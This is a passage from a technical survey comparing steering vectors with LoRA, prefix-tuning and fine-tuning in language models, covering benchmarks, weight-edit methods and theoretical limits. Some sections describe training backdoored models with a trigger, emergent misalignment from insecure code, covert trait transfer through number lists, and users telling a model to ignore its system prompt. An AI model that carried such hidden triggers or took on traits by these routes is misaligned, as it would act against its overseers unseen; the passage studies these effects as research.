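For example, suppose a layer takes one number, x, as input. Let F be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and let W = 1. The output then has slope 1 for negative x and slope 2 for positive x. Changing W alters only the slope for positive x. Steering multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the second stays twice the first. Neither method alone can produce the absolute value of x, which has slopes −1 and 1. Together they can, because setting W = −2 gives slopes 1 and −1, and multiplying the output by −1 turns these into −1 and 1.

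In general, the combination can reach any target Ax + BF(x) with an invertible A, by setting S = A − I and ΔW = A⁻¹B − W. (The published proof has (A − I)⁻¹ where A⁻¹ belongs, apparently a slip.)

### How close the accuracy comes

Adila and colleagues tested their adapter on six tasks: three of question answering and commonsense reasoning, two of mathematics, and ListOps, in which the model computes the result of nested operations on lists of digits. In the preprint, they report an average accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning, using about 0.04 percent of the parameters. In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, they report a gap of 0.4 to 1.5 percent. The table shows how far the other methods were above or below full fine-tuning in the preprint, in average points. The last two columns are smaller versions of their own method.

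| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | ReFT, rank 8 | Rank-one adapter after each block | One constant vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.1 | −2.8 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The abstract says that the method consistently outperforms LoRA. It did so on average for the two smallest models, but on Qwen3-4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the rank-8 steering adapter scored 0.9 points below it. LoRA did use about ten times as many parameters as the steering adapter.

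The last two columns are the most relevant to constant vectors. Letting the amount added vary with the input raised scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points on three of the models and made no difference on Llama-3.2-1B. Constant vectors did surprisingly well on some tasks, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), where Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.7 percent with them and 91.6 with full fine-tuning. On ListOps, however, Qwen3-4B fell short of full fine-tuning by 11.8 points with constant vectors, 13.5 with rank-one adapters and 3.1 with rank-8 adapters. Closing most of that gap took more directions, and letting the amount vary with the input didn't help on its own.

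These gaps leave out the base model's score, so they don't show how much of fine-tuning's improvement steering recovers. Full fine-tuning is also a weak baseline in some cases. On GSM8K, it reached only 44.0 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and 37.0 percent with Qwen3-4B, which is low for models of their size and easy to match.

Results from other kinds of training were similar. After instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for full fine-tuning and 10.5 percent for the better LoRA, with standard errors of about half a point. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 from 10.2 percent to 84.7 percent with the steering adapter and 81.5 percent with LoRA. The starting score is so low for a model already trained to reason that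 much of the gain probably came from finishing the answer in the expected form.

An adapter can match the fine-tuned model's accuracy without imitating the model. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle vectors were close to low-rank. But when they replaced the oracle with the best linear map from activations to those vectors, the model's output probabilities were usually about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or farther. Linear adapters trained directly on the task still scored well, and may have done so by finding a different solution.

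Adila and colleagues also report that nonlinear adapters did no better than linear ones on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion or more parameters, and they take this as support for the first-order analysis. This result supports using a linear adapter, but it doesn't test whether fine-tuning changes the weights by a small enough amount for the first-order approximation to hold.

Training LoRA and the steering adapter together should help if the two express different functions. At first it helped little, because the gradients for both depend on the same remaining errors early in training, and on real data their dominant output directions ended up closely aligned. When the adapter was forced to write only in directions perpendicular to LoRA's, the combination reached 88.5 percent accuracy on BoolQ with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 84.7 for a rank-8 LoRA alone. This was the largest gain over that baseline.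 But the combination trained nearly twice as many parameters as the rank-8 LoRA, and a rank-16 LoRA with slightly more parameters than the combination scored 88.4. Over nine pairs of models and tasks, the combination beat the rank-16 LoRA by at most 0.6 points and once scored 5.0 points lower. The ReLU argument is sound, but these experiments give little sign that the extra functions matter in practice.

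### Trained vectors, LoRA and prompting compared

Constant vectors do better when the task is to bring a concept into every answer. Wu and colleagues compared them with LoRA and prompting on AxBench, a benchmark of such tasks. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that fails on any one scores close to zero.

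The vectors and LoRAs in the table were trained with the preference objective that Wu and colleagues propose. When the intervention is on, this objective rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to the answer with the concept than to the answer without it, and it rewards the opposite when the intervention is reversed.

| Model and set of concepts | Prompting | Trained steering vector | LoRA, rank 4 |
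|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, first set | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, second set | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-2-9B, first set | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-2-9B, second set | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 |

LoRA did best on the 2B model and prompting on all the larger ones. From 9B upwards, the single vector matched or beat LoRA, even though LoRA had a higher rank and acted on four layers. A LoRA that size should be able to express nearly everything a vector can, so its low scores more likely come from how it was trained than from a lack of capacity. Wu and colleagues suspect that a longer search for good settings would raise them.

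Prompting also suppressed concepts better than the vectors did, except when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In that case, the trained vector scored 0.734 on Gemma-3-27B, while the system prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. The vector stays in the activations whatever the user writes, so a user can't remove it by telling the model to ignore an instruction.

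Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, made a more recent comparison on ten subsets of AxBench concepts, with all three kinds of change at the same layer. They write them in one formula,

h_out = (W + m₁ΔW) h + (b + m₂Δb),

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. A steering vector changes only b, LoRA changes only W, and what they call local weight tuning changes both. Since the formula leaves out normalisation and places no limit on ΔW, it is a common notation for the methods and doesn't prove that one can imitate another.

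With the preference objective of Wu and colleagues, the vector scored 1.56 on Gemma-2-9B and LoRA scored 1.65. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the vector scored 1.64 and LoRA 1.40. Local tuning of the down matrix scored 1.64 on Gemma and 1.42 on Qwen, while an untrained contrastive vector scored 1.06 and 1.00. Neither the trained vector nor the trained weight changes scored higher on both models, so training matters more for these scores than whether the change is to W or to b.

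AxBench is a favourable test for a constant vector because steering towards a concept, such as apple trees, is useful at almost any token. In ListOps, the right change depends on the list, so a constant vector is not well suited to it.

### Why stronger steering degrades the text

The multipliers in the formula let Xu and colleagues vary the strength of each method after training. They measured the effect on pairs of answers to the same question, one with the target concept (A⁺) and one without it (A⁻). Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second:

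preference = log( P(A⁺) / P(A⁻) ).

Utility is the log-odds of giving either of the two answers:

utility = log( (P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻)) ).

Suppose the model gives the first answer a probability of 3 percent and the second 1 percent. Its preference is log 3, or 1.1, and its utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.02 percent, preference doubles to 2.2 while utility falls to −6.2. The model now favours the concept more strongly but is much less likely to write either answer. Utility is a rough measure of quality, because it also falls when the model switches to an equally good third answer.

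Steering vectors, LoRA and local weight tuning produced similar curves on both models. Preference grew roughly in proportion to strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that normal activations lie near a small region of the activation space, and that the later layers can process them reliably only there. A validity factor D(m), between 0 and 1, falls as the strength m moves the activation away from this region. Their model is

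preference = (αm + β) D(m) + c,

where α measures how well the added vector aligns with the preference direction. Utility has no term that grows with m, so it depends on D(m) alone. In a simple case with D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/4), α = 1 and the other terms zero, preference is 0.8 at strength 1, reaches its maximum of 1.0 at strength 2 and drops back to 0.6 at strength 6. By then D(m) is only 0.1.

The fitted curves explain more than 95 percent of the variance in most settings. But the full version of D has six adjustable parameters, three for each sign of m, and the preference curve adds three more. A curve that flexible would fit most smooth data, so the fit doesn't establish that leaving a region of normal activations damages the text. The measurements are more reliable than that explanation, and they show that scaling up a LoRA involves the same trade-off as scaling up a steering vector.

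### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

A steering vector is added at every token, including those where the behaviour is irrelevant, which may account for some of the damage. To reduce this damage, *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts the vector into rank-one edits of the parts of the model that already contribute to the behaviour. The method needs no gradient descent.

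It starts with a contrastive vector v for the output of each attention or MLP sublayer. A component is either one attention head's part of the output matrix or the column of the down matrix that belongs to a single hidden unit. Each component W gets an edit with write vector v̂, which is v scaled to length 1, and read vector Wᵀv. Because Wᵀv measures how strongly the component is already writing along v, the edit simplifies to

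ΔW = c v̂ v̂ᵀW.

It multiplies the part of the component's output along v by 1 + c and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting c to −1 would remove that part.

The strength depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for an average input. Components with |g| below a threshold get no edit. For the others, the strength has the same sign as g and is proportional to how far |g| exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and a scale of 0.2, for example, g values of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 give strengths of 1, −0.5 and 0. A positive strength amplifies a component that usually writes along v, and a negative one weakens a component that usually writes against it, so both move the average output towards v.

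Sun and colleagues tested the edits on refusing harmful requests, preferring true answers and shortening chains of reasoning, using two models for each. When performance on unrelated tasks was equal, the edits beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on reasoning length. The useful edits for safety and truthfulness were in a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over MLP units in many layers.

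One of their variants helps to show whether input dependence matters. It replaces the read vector with the average input, which should make the amount added more nearly constant. On average across the six models, the score for the target behaviour hardly changed (0.76 instead of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1), but performance on other tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.41. The size of this drop varied widely between models. In the truthfulness experiments, accuracy on other tasks fell from 62.7 to 25.3 percent on Llama-3-8B but didn't fall on Gemma-2-2B.

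Sun and colleagues also trained rank-one LoRAs on the examples that show the desired behaviour. These had almost no effect, although they could have represented the successful edits exactly. All the heads in a layer share the same v, so their edits together make a single rank-one change to the attention output matrix, and the edits to the hidden units do the same for the down matrix. The LoRAs covered both matrices in every layer. Their failure must therefore come from the small set of examples or the training procedure, rather than from limited capacity, to which Sun and colleagues attribute it.

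## Do trained adapters turn out to add one fixed vector?

Some rank-64 adapters learn to add nearly the same vector whatever the text, even though they can write in 64 independent directions and mix them differently at every token. Wang, Engels and colleagues reported the clearest cases in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, where out-of-context reasoning means acting on something that the training examples imply but never state.

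### Four tasks with something left unsaid

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on four tasks. For each task, they tested the model on something it could only have worked out from the training examples.

| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choices between two options, where the correct one is always the risky one (or always the safe one), without labels | Is the model inclined to take risks? |
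| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities | Which city is it, and what is true of it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random name | What does the function do? |
| Backdoor | Risky choices when the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Does the model have such a trigger? |

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA only on the MLPs, in two versions. The larger version changed all three MLP matrices in every layer, and the smaller one changed only the down matrix of a single layer. The smaller version often did as well or better. On functions and locations, the larger version did very poorly on the test, which they attribute to overfitting. No method did well on the backdoor test. The best single layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo as the hidden city. They analyzed what an adapter adds only for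 these single-layer adapters.

### Comparing what the adapter adds at different tokens

For each adapter, Wang and colleagues collected the vectors d = ΔWz that it adds at 40 tokens, 20 from the end of a training example and 20 from the end of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They left out the earliest tokens, where the vectors are sometimes very long. They then computed the absolute cosine similarity of all 780 pairs. For risk, locations and functions, nearly all values were close to 1. The plot doesn't include the backdoor task.

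A rank-one adapter would pass this test automatically, because it can only add multiples of its write vector b, but a rank-64 adapter could have failed. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, an earlier write-up of the risk and backdoor experiments, reports the same result for a rank-4 adapter at layer 22. On about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage on poetry, every pair had a cosine close to 1 except those involving the first token. The write-up concludes that LoRA had simply learned to add a vector to the MLP.

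High absolute cosines don't quite establish that a trained adapter adds one fixed vector, because they ignore the length and sign of the vectors. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they write that the adapter learned to "(conditionally)" add a vector along a single direction.

The inputs alone can also produce high cosines. If all the inputs to a matrix share a large average, almost any ΔW will turn them into similar outputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured this effect on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks by comparing the change that a LoRA causes in the model's activations on each input with the average change. The mean cosine was 0.91 for trained LoRAs and 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline, so values close to 1 are weaker evidence than they look. A better test is to replace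 the adapter with a constant vector and see whether the behaviour persists.

### Extracting a vector from an adapter

Wang and colleagues found the direction v̂ of this constant vector in two ways from the adapter's outputs d₁ to d₂₀ on one passage. The first takes the outputs' first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The second scales each output to length 1 and averages the results, so that a few long vectors don't dominate. For example, if the outputs are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 20), the plain average is (1.3, 6.7), which points mostly along the long vector. The average of the unit vectors is (0.67, 0.33), which is closer in direction to the two short ones.

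In both recipes, the length of the steering vector is the average projection of the outputs onto v̂:

v = [ (1/20) Σᵢ dᵢ · v̂ ] v̂.

This also determines the sign, which a principal component leaves open, because reversing v̂ reverses the projection as well. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the mean first, so if the adapter added exactly the same vector at every token, nothing would remain. With the mean subtracted, the method works only because the adapter adds different amounts of the shared direction at different tokens.

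On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. So the constant part of the adapter accounts for much of the behaviour here, but probably not all of it.

The logit lens gives a readable result for the model trained to make safe choices. The ten tokens closest to the layer-22 vector include words for lowering and reducing in several languages, "cautious" and "cautions", and also "clarinet". The vectors for the other tasks don't appear to have readable meanings. For example, the top tokens for Tokyo are mostly word fragments.

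### Training the vector directly

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, starting from a random vector of length 1. These matched or outperformed the LoRAs on risk, locations and functions. According to *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, the risk dataset had only 288 questions, 80 percent of which were used for training. A typical question offers a choice between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none.

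These vectors are not quite equivalent to a bias. Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the last token before the answer in the risk and backdoor tasks, and only at the tokens of the code name in the functions and locations tasks. A LoRA has to detect the code name from its inputs, but here the researchers chose the positions themselves. They also added the vector to the MLP's output before Gemma's normalisation step, so the amount that reached the residual stream could still vary between inputs.

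For a hidden city or function, an obvious candidate for the right vector is the model's average activation on the real name, such as "London", minus its activation on the code name. This difference vector works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had low similarity to one another. In the risk experiment, the trained vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the one extracted from the LoRA, perhaps because many directions have the same effect.

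Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept, such as caution or London, and uses it in many computations. Both kinds of training would then push activations towards this representation, which would explain why the model also answers questions unlike those in its training data. Training is unlikely to find one particular vector, because the cosines between seeds are low, but several different vectors could still activate the same concept.

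In the backdoor experiment, a vector added at the last token of every prompt made the model choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise, with close to 100 percent accuracy on held-out prompts. The vector is the same in both cases, but later attention layers can combine it with the trigger elsewhere in the prompt. Neither the vector nor LoRA led the model to report that it had a backdoor, and both scored below the original model on that test. Since both failed, the test doesn't show whether a LoRA can learn some kinds of out-of-context reasoning that a vector can't.

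The conditional behaviour may also depend on the task's design. In the earlier write-up, accuracy on the choices themselves was much worse when the model had to behave normally without the trigger than when it had to always choose the safe option without it.

### The same test with rank-one adapters

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with a rank-one adapter on a single down matrix. They trained models to make risky choices, and also to write insecure code and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word. Each score is the share of answers in which the model correctly describes what it has learned to do.

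| Task | Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | Rank-one LoRA, one layer | First principal component | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The trained vectors matched or beat the rank-one adapters on every task, and the extracted vectors came close. In Make Me Say, the larger LoRA did better than any vector. To check that the effect was specific to each task, Bozoukov and colleagues swapped vectors between risky choices and insecure code. The swapped vectors scored only 0.10 to 0.22. Cosines between the two tasks' vectors were mostly near zero, with a few as large as 0.27 in absolute value.

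In the insecure-code model, a version of Qwen, the adapter's first principal component should be its write vector b, up to sign. But the published cosine with the write vector for risky choices is 0.02 for b and −0.27 for the component, so the two are different directions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the drop from 0.85 to 0.76 comes from fixing the amount or from using a different direction.

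### Adapters that reduce less cleanly to a vector

Extraction works less well for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B shows this behaviour after training with an adapter on a single middle layer. A vector averaged from such an adapter's outputs also produces the behaviour, but only when scaled to 20 to 150 times its natural size, depending on the layer. At the strength needed to match the adapter, the text is less coherent.

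The large multipliers count against the idea that the adapter works by adding this vector, because the vector should then have roughly the right effect at its natural size. But the averages came from unrelated text, where the adapter may add much less than it does on the questions that bring out the behaviour. Using one layer may also be too restrictive. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) added averaged differences at several layers, at three times their natural size, and got more harmful answers than the fine-tuned models gave.

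Adapters trained without a target concept reduce to vectors even less often. In an exploratory run on Qwen1.5-14B, 20 sets of rank-two adapters on every layer were trained only to make the model's answers differ from the original ones. Five of the 20, or 25 percent, corresponded closely to vectors made from the average activation differences. One of the others made the model rude almost all the time, but its vectors didn't reproduce the rudeness. The 25 percent is rough because it depends on another language model's descriptions of how each version behaved, and because the agreement scores ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86, with no obvious cutoff for a close match.

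### Constant shifts on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, on average, even on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the rest had learned to give harmful advice, express a love of cats, or play a word-guessing game. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 samples of ordinary text.

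These averages revealed the subject of the training. When Minder and colleagues translated them into tokens with a method related to the logit lens, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to that subject. Adding a scaled-up average to the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

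An average exists whether or not the individual shifts agree, so none of this shows that the shift is constant. Minder and colleagues did test whether the direction matters to the model. Let P be the projection onto the average shift. They replaced the fine-tuned activation h_ft with

P h_base + (I − P) h_ft,

which restores the original model's value along that one direction and leaves the rest alone. The loss on the fine-tuning data went up in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it went down for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, so there the shift had been harming predictions. Minder and colleagues interpret this as overfitting: every training document concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by having that subject constantly in mind. For Gemma 3, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

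### Adapters on every layer

Gröger and colleagues measured how much of the change is constant. They split the change in the activations after each layer into its average over inputs and a remainder:

F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = F̄ + F̃(x).

The remainder averages to zero, so the mean squared length of F is ‖F̄‖² plus the mean of ‖F̃(x)‖². The shared part's fraction of this total is 1 if every input gets the same shift. If two inputs get shifts of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average shift is (3, 0) and the fraction is 9/10.

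They trained rank-8 LoRAs on all the matrices in every layer of 18 language models, for the 17 tasks and for 9 behaviours, such as answering in a certain language or applying a letter cipher. The shared part made up 83 percent of the total on the tasks and 71 percent on the behaviours. With full fine-tuning, it made up 81 percent on the tasks. They compared different inputs at their last token, just before the model answers, whereas Wang and colleagues compared different tokens within a text.

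Gröger and colleagues then replaced each LoRA's output with its average, so that each matrix received one constant vector at every position. Without further training, this kept 85 percent of the LoRA's improvement on the tasks and 86 percent on the behaviours. This is much stronger evidence than the cosines, because it shows that the constant part alone can produce most of the improvement.

But the constant part was often unnecessary. Subtracting it and keeping only the remainder preserved 61 percent of the improvement on the tasks, and two other ways of removing it preserved 84 and 75 percent. The LoRAs must therefore be partly redundant, since either part alone can produce much of the improvement. On behaviours that require the same style or format every time, the remainder alone preserved only 33 percent.

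Adding a constant to every matrix's output also differs from adding a steering vector, since some of these constants go through a softmax or a gate first. Gröger and colleagues tested steering vectors directly by training one per layer from scratch. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6 percent with the vectors, 74.5 percent with a rank-8 LoRA and 62.0 percent for the original models. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8 percent, so it was a weak baseline here. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 trained parameters and the LoRA had 9.2 million.

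### When training settles on a constant vector

Whether a trained adapter ends up adding one fixed vector seems to depend less on the adapter's size than on whether adding the same vector helps on nearly every training example. The gradient for a constant vector is a sum over tokens, so a weak but consistent signal can add up to more than a strong one that keeps changing sign. A component of 0.05 in the same direction at 10,000 tokens adds up to 500, while a component of 1 with a random sign at each token typically adds up to about 100.

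Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied training data that carry this kind of signal. In one example, they told a "teacher" model that it loves cats, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on those lists. The student came to prefer cats too. The teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, and the student's average shift became increasingly aligned with that vector during training. Resetting the student to the original model's value along the direction of this shift removed more than half of the preference. Adding the direction to the original model produced the preference, though not at full strength in Qwen.

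The fixed vector doesn't have to correspond to a concept. When Blank and colleagues generated the training data by steering the teacher with random vectors, the student learned those too, though without any recognisable change in its preferences. A single concept such as caution favours learning one fixed vector because it gives all the training examples something in common, and an arbitrary direction can do the same.

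The training method matters when the signal is this weak. The student acquired the preference with LoRA and Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately. With plain gradient descent, it reached a similar loss without acquiring the preference, because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Full fine-tuning also failed to transfer the preference in all three models that Blank and colleagues tried. Low rank is probably not essential when the signal is stronger. For seven of their behaviours, Gröger and colleagues trained full-size updates to the same matrices, and the shared part made up 95 percent of what these updates added, compared with 90 percent for LoRA. But on behaviours that ask for a fixed style or format, the shared part alone kept 69 percent of the improvement, compared with 87 percent for LoRA.

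Restricting the adapter to one layer prevented the overfitting that ruined Wang and colleagues' larger adapters on two tasks. It also makes the added vectors easy to measure, because no changes in earlier layers alter the inputs. But Gröger and colleagues' results with adapters on every layer show that a constant part can produce most of the improvement without this restriction. It produces less when the model has to learn an arbitrary rule from the examples. For a letter cipher and a lookup table, the constant part kept 74 percent of the improvement, compared with 92 percent for rules the base model could already follow, such as returning the last word of the input.

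Narrow training data are probably the most important condition. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 samples of ordinary text to 40,000 documents about a false fact, the readable shift became much smaller, and with 80,000 samples the effect of steering with it nearly disappeared. Adding ordinary text also made Llama 3.2 learn the false facts less well, but it weakened learning much less in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In those two models, the constant shift seems to have encoded mainly the documents' shared subject, and much of what the models learned about that subject didn't depend on the shift. Broad chat tuning left little or no detectable constant shift.

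## Which behaviours can a single direction not express?

Adding a constant vector can't change how a model ranks two inputs if every later computation is linear. Suppose a model scores its state h with the readout w = (1, 0), and two texts give the states (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores w · h are 1 and −1. Any steering vector v adds the same amount, w · v, to both scores, so the first text stays 2 points ahead. A rank-one adapter with read vector a = (1, 0) and write vector b = (−2, 0) has an activation of 1 on the first text and −1 on the second. It adds (−2, 0) to the first state and (2, 0) to the second, which swaps the scores.

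The same limit applies to a vector added to the final residual stream of a language model. Whether "yes" scores higher than "no" depends on the sign of a linear function of that stream, because the last normalisation only divides by a positive number. Adding the vector moves the threshold between the two answers by the same amount for every question. This can make the model more likely to say yes, but it can't reverse every answer.

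### What later layers can do with a constant

When a vector is added at an earlier layer, the nonlinear steps that follow can make its effect depend on the input. Suppose a later MLP has two hidden units. One outputs h₁ times ReLU(h₂), and the other outputs −h₁ times ReLU(−h₂), so their sum is h₁h₂. The two texts, with states (1, 1) and (−1, 1), still score 1 and −1. Adding the constant (0, −2) changes the states to (1, −1) and (−1, −1), whose scores are −1 and 1.

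The constant has swapped the order, but only by switching off one unit and switching on another that was already in the weights. If the model has only the first unit, a constant can reduce both scores to zero but cannot reverse their order.

Attention can also make a constant vector's effect depend on the text. If we ignore normalisation and position, a vector added to the stream at every token acts as a bias on both the queries and the keys. The key part cancels in the softmax, while the query part adds an amount to each token j's attention score that doesn't depend on which token i is attending to it. The vector can therefore make tokens throughout the text attend more to a trigger word, but have little effect when there is no trigger. Something like this may explain the backdoor experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, where the same vector led to opposite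 choices with and without the trigger.

Adding a constant vector can't give the attention score a term that depends on query token i and key token j together. If a head doesn't already match pronouns with names, a constant vector can make every token attend more to names, but it can't make only the pronouns do so. A rank-one change to the query matrix adds such a term to the score: (a · x_i)(b · k_j), up to a scale factor.

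### What a rank-one adapter's gate can compute

The adapter activation a · x scales the write vector b, and it is a weighted sum of the input's entries. Suppose a direction in the input measures whether a text asks for legal advice, with a value of 1 for legal questions, 0.2 for most other texts and 0 for a few. An adapter that reads this direction adds a fifth of its full effect to most other texts. If the input has a constant coordinate, the adapter can use it to subtract 0.2, but then it pushes the texts at 0 the opposite way. It cannot add b when the value is above 0.5 and add nothing when the value is below.

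The gate also cannot make the adapter act only when two conditions both hold. Let p and q each be 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The adapter's activation has the form αp + βq + γ. It must be zero when neither condition holds, so γ = 0, and zero when only one holds, so α = β = 0. But then it is also zero when both hold. If all four cases are equally common, the best approximation is 0.5p + 0.5q − 0.25, which gives 0.75 when both conditions hold, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does.

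However, the base model may already compute the combination. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(p + q − 1) outputs 1 only when both conditions hold, and an adapter on the down matrix can read that unit directly. Each MLP in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, so such an adapter can use many conditions that the model already computes.

A higher rank at the same matrix gives the adapter more scores, each with its own write vector. The adapter can then make the model use formal language for legal questions and simple words for children, which a rank-one adapter can't do if the two changes need different directions. But the added vector is still a linear function of the input, so no rank solves the problem with p and q. Like the absolute value in Adila and colleagues' ReLU example, the missing function also needs a change elsewhere. Adapters on several layers can provide that change, because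 each alters the input to the next layer's nonlinear steps.

Software can use a threshold to decide when to add a steering vector. *TASK Memory* (2026) describes CAST, which adds a vector only when the hidden state is similar to a separate condition vector. The paper's own method also chooses between two vectors for each query. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested the effect of a threshold. His gate compares the subject of the current conversation with that of a stored one and allows steering only above a certain similarity. With the gate, 98 percent of replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those of the unsteered model. Without it, only 6 percent were identical for Qwen3.5-2B and 10 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

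### Limits proved for prefixes

The best-known theorem about this kind of limit concerns prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors and places them in front of the text at every layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does to an attention head. Suppose the prefix has one vector s and token i gives it a share α_i of its attention. The attention on the other tokens then shrinks by the factor 1 − α_i, and the head's output changes from t_i to

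α_i W_V s + (1 − α_i) t_i.

A prefix reduces the attention to all the other tokens in the same proportion. If "tomato" attends to "salad" more than to any of the others, it still does so with any prefix. Petrov and colleagues describe the effect as a bias in a fixed direction. More precisely, the output moves towards a fixed point, W_V s, since the change is α_i(W_V s − t_i), and its direction varies with t_i.

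A longer prefix allows a mixture of several fixed points. But in the inspected prefixes, the attention on each prefix position was nearly constant across inputs, so the extra directions went largely unused.

In one experiment, a small transformer with one layer and one head had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while a one-vector prefix reached 0 percent. The fully tuned model had learned to attend to the large digits first, but the prefix-tuned one still attended to the small ones. Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. Another small transformer had learned four tasks without any indication of which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task to at least 90 percent.

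Prefixes could also combine skills a model already had. A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, which included sorting and adding one to every digit, learned through a prefix to do those two in succession with 93 percent accuracy. With a prefix, the same model reached only 1 percent on double histogram, a task that replaces each number with how often it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). In a 4-layer model, rank-one LoRA on the MLPs reached 92 percent on this task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0 percent.

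This comparison is the clearest evidence that a small parameter count alone doesn't explain the failure. It also complicates the attention-based explanation, because the LoRA left every attention matrix unchanged. It must have produced any new attention patterns the task required by changing what the MLPs passed to the next layer. Petrov and colleagues note that they used toy models, and they didn't train constant steering vectors.

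*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that the proportions are fixed only within one layer, because a prefix at a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in higher layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes perform badly even though they significantly change the attention patterns of large language models, and concludes that an inability to change attention isn't the reason. Both findings are compatible with the theorem, but the second weakens it as an explanation of failures in practice. Prefixes may also fail because a prefix vector has to both attract attention and determine the direction of the change, which Petrov and colleagues suggest as the reason for the unused directions. A steering vector doesn't have to attract attention, so results for prefixes may understate what it can do.

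A more general reason not to apply limits on prompting directly to vectors is that adding a vector almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can produce, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026). For example, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence that conditions it, and argues that some target tasks are out of reach for any prompt and require tuning the weights. A steering vector is not evidence in this sense, so it isn't clear whether it shares the limits of prompts or can reach those tasks as weight tuning can.

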